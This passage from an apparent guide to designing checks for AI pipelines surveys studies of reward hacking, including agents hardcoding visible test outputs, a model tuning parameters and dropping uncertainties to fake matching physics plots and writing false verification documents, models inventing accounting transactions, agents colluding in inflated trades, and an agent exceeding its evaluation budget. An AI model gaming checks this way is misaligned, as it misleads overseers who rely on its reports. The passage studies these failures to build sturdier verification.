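The check in this example is sound, meaning it never rejects a correct answer, but it can still pass a wrong one. Unlimited retries are safe only with a check that never passes a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. Retries do less harm if the pipeline keeps making the same mistake, since a check that catches it once will usually catch it again.

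Retrying can of course produce right answers too. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes the check, and a the probability that it is right and passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that after N attempts the pipeline returns a right answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave a/s unchanged. If the pipeline gets a hard question right 10% of the time, and the check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.10 and s is 0.19, so the chance of returning a right answer cannot exceed 53%. Adding more judges of the same kind may not raise this limit much. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

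Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs. They accepted the first program that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to see whether it was right. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one, the best number could be zero.

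### Adjusting the answer to fit the check

A pipeline that has access to what a check compares can pass it by changing the wrong side of the comparison. Suppose the pool's pipeline leaves out the boiler efficiency, and the verifier reports that the energy balance doesn't close. The right correction is to raise the fuel from 372,300 to 438,000 kWh. Lowering the heat to 316,455 kWh also closes the balance, but it leaves the bill at 37,230 euros, which is too low.

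The round trip would still expose the error, unless the pipeline also had information about that test and lowered its stated evaporation rate from 0.20 to 0.17, which looks just as plausible. Some models did much the same with differential equations. When instructed to conserve energy, they did so along incorrect trajectories.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could run visible tests of each feature as often as they liked. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding any requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but one agent, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. More searching did not reliably close the gap.

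In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' expected outputs over this compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that failed when combined, though each worked on its own. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

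Training a model to pass a check can make exploits more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Training on the answers that pass is also risky. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that sampling many solutions to hard problems lets more wrong ones pass the check and enter the training data.

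### A physics calculation in 102 tasks

In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations fail at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there.

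Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts and edited no files. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks one at a time and wrote a summary of each for later reference. After three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft, with plots in which the theory agreed with a simulation.

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot, Claude left out one of the three kinds of uncertainty he had asked for because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

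Claude's own checks were little help. After a few days of corrections, it found no more mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler calculation, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that this was the problem, but Claude corrected the formula after a single prompt.

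He also had Claude run the field's standard cross-checks. One tests whether the prediction is independent of an arbitrary scale used in the calculation, and another tests whether the result reduces to a known simpler result in the appropriate limit. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code. Claude could run one in about five minutes, but he had to specify which ones to run. GPT and Gemini caught other errors, though in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

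The correct final plot looks similar to the earlier faked one, so no check on appearance could have told them apart. This is one expert's account of one project with a model that is now a year old, and it doesn't include a count of the errors each method found. But it shows why a builder should choose the cross-checks instead of leaving the choice to the pipeline.

### A year of bookkeeping

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close its books month by month. Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models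 sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then struggled to correct the entries.

The models kept passing the reconciliation checks anyway. Penrose explains, in passages quoted in a discussion on the news site frontpage, that a model could invent transactions or bring in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, even though the instructions explicitly forbade this. An invented transaction does more damage than an open discrepancy because it hides the original error and carries a false balance into the next month.

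This work is still difficult for newer models. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports a test by the software company DualEntry in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but only 50% on closing the month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Claude Fable 5 led on 160 accounting tasks, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. These scores don't show whether errors still grow over a year, or what the models do when the books don't balance.

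### Making a check harder to pass

A pipeline can pass a check on totals by inventing a transaction. This is much less likely to work if the check matches every entry to its own line on the bank statement and the pipeline can't edit the statement.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) measured the effect of making a check stricter. AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade, and two roasters each had to earn $8,000 in 30 days or be replaced. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as an asset worth $12,000, so the books balanced.

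The researchers then added an end-of-period revaluation of all stock at market prices. The table shows in how many of three runs GPT-6 Astra and its rival made such a trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Without revaluation | With revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter rule made the trades rare, but the two GPT-6 Astra agents adapted. They stopped selling one kind of coffee to shops, which influenced the market price, and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

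Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, also ended the trades at inflated prices. An explicit ban wasn't enough in AccountingBench, so builders shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

A pipeline also needs an acceptable way to fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The instructions took priority, so any program that passed the tests had broken them. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed the altered tests 54% of the time. When it could stop and ask for human help, the rate fell to 9%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Such an option also gives a model an alternative to reporting "solved" beside a load it has just calculated to be impossible.

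### Hiding and varying the checks

Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, and the share of impossible tasks that models passed fell almost to zero. Some of that drop follows directly from hiding the tests, since a model can hardly tailor its answer to a contradictory result it can't see. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because visible tests help a model find honest mistakes, so it makes sense to show the pipeline some checks and keep others hidden for the final decision.

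Hidden checks are good at exposing answers tailored to the visible ones. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained memorised test values or a similar trick, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. But a failure doesn't prove that the pipeline exploited the visible checks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that an honest but incomplete solution can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

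The pipeline must not have access to the hidden checks. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) describe an early version of a simulated tax audit in which the agents could open a file about the planted errors. The agent had read the file in most of the runs the researchers examined.

A pipeline can learn something about even a well-hidden check each time it sees the result. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker saw only its scores on 200 hidden items. With 8,000 queries, it raised its score well above its true performance in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, drawing a fresh sample of items each time, or releasing only one score prevented this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that attackers gained more from results for separate tasks than from an overall score. Both studies used deliberate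 attacks with thousands of submissions, so an ordinary pipeline would learn much less from ten attempts. Still, a hidden check should return only a pass or a failure, preferably only once.

Varying a check makes it harder to prepare for. If the verifier always tests the pool at 89% humidity, where evaporation stops, a program can return zero at that value and ignore humidity everywhere else. The correct bill is about 44% lower at 70% humidity than at 55%, but this program would show no change. A verifier that picks the humidity at random would expose the shortcut. Variation also helps with unintentional errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that a simulation run with a single set of random numbers can confirm a false claim by chance.

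### Limiting attempts and logging failures

In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the pass rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Whether allowing them is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

A limit on submissions can also change how an agent uses them. *AutoMark* (2026) had AI agents design hidden markers for AI-written text. One agent, using Claude Opus 5, spent its four submissions on a single design. After the first failed a statistical test, the second changed one component, the third restored it and multiplied the p-values by 4, and the fourth was the same code with a new description. Twelve later agents had one submission each, and all submitted different designs. In another run, agents with one submission left tried 15 new designs privately before choosing one.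 These are only two runs, but they suggest that a tight limit encourages agents to look for a better answer instead of adjusting a rejected one.

The more attempts a pipeline is allowed, the larger the share of wrong answers a check has to catch on each one. With ten attempts, it has to catch about 99% to keep the chance that any wrong answer passes below 10%. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) applies the same principle to collections of add-ons for AI agents by dividing the permitted risk of error among all the submissions in a line of revisions. Failed attempts must count toward the limit, or a pipeline could start afresh after each one.

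A log of failed attempts also helps identify which passing answers are more likely to be wrong, which a record of only the final pass can't do. Suppose a pipeline makes up to ten attempts at each question, stopping when an answer passes the check. Each attempt is right 95% of the time on 900 easy questions and 5% of the time on 100 hard ones, and the check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. About 1.6% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with about 40% of those that pass on later attempts.

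Ordinary code should count the evaluations an agent uses. In one run described in *VeRO* (2026), an agent that was allowed eight evaluations listed nine and concluded that it was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared".
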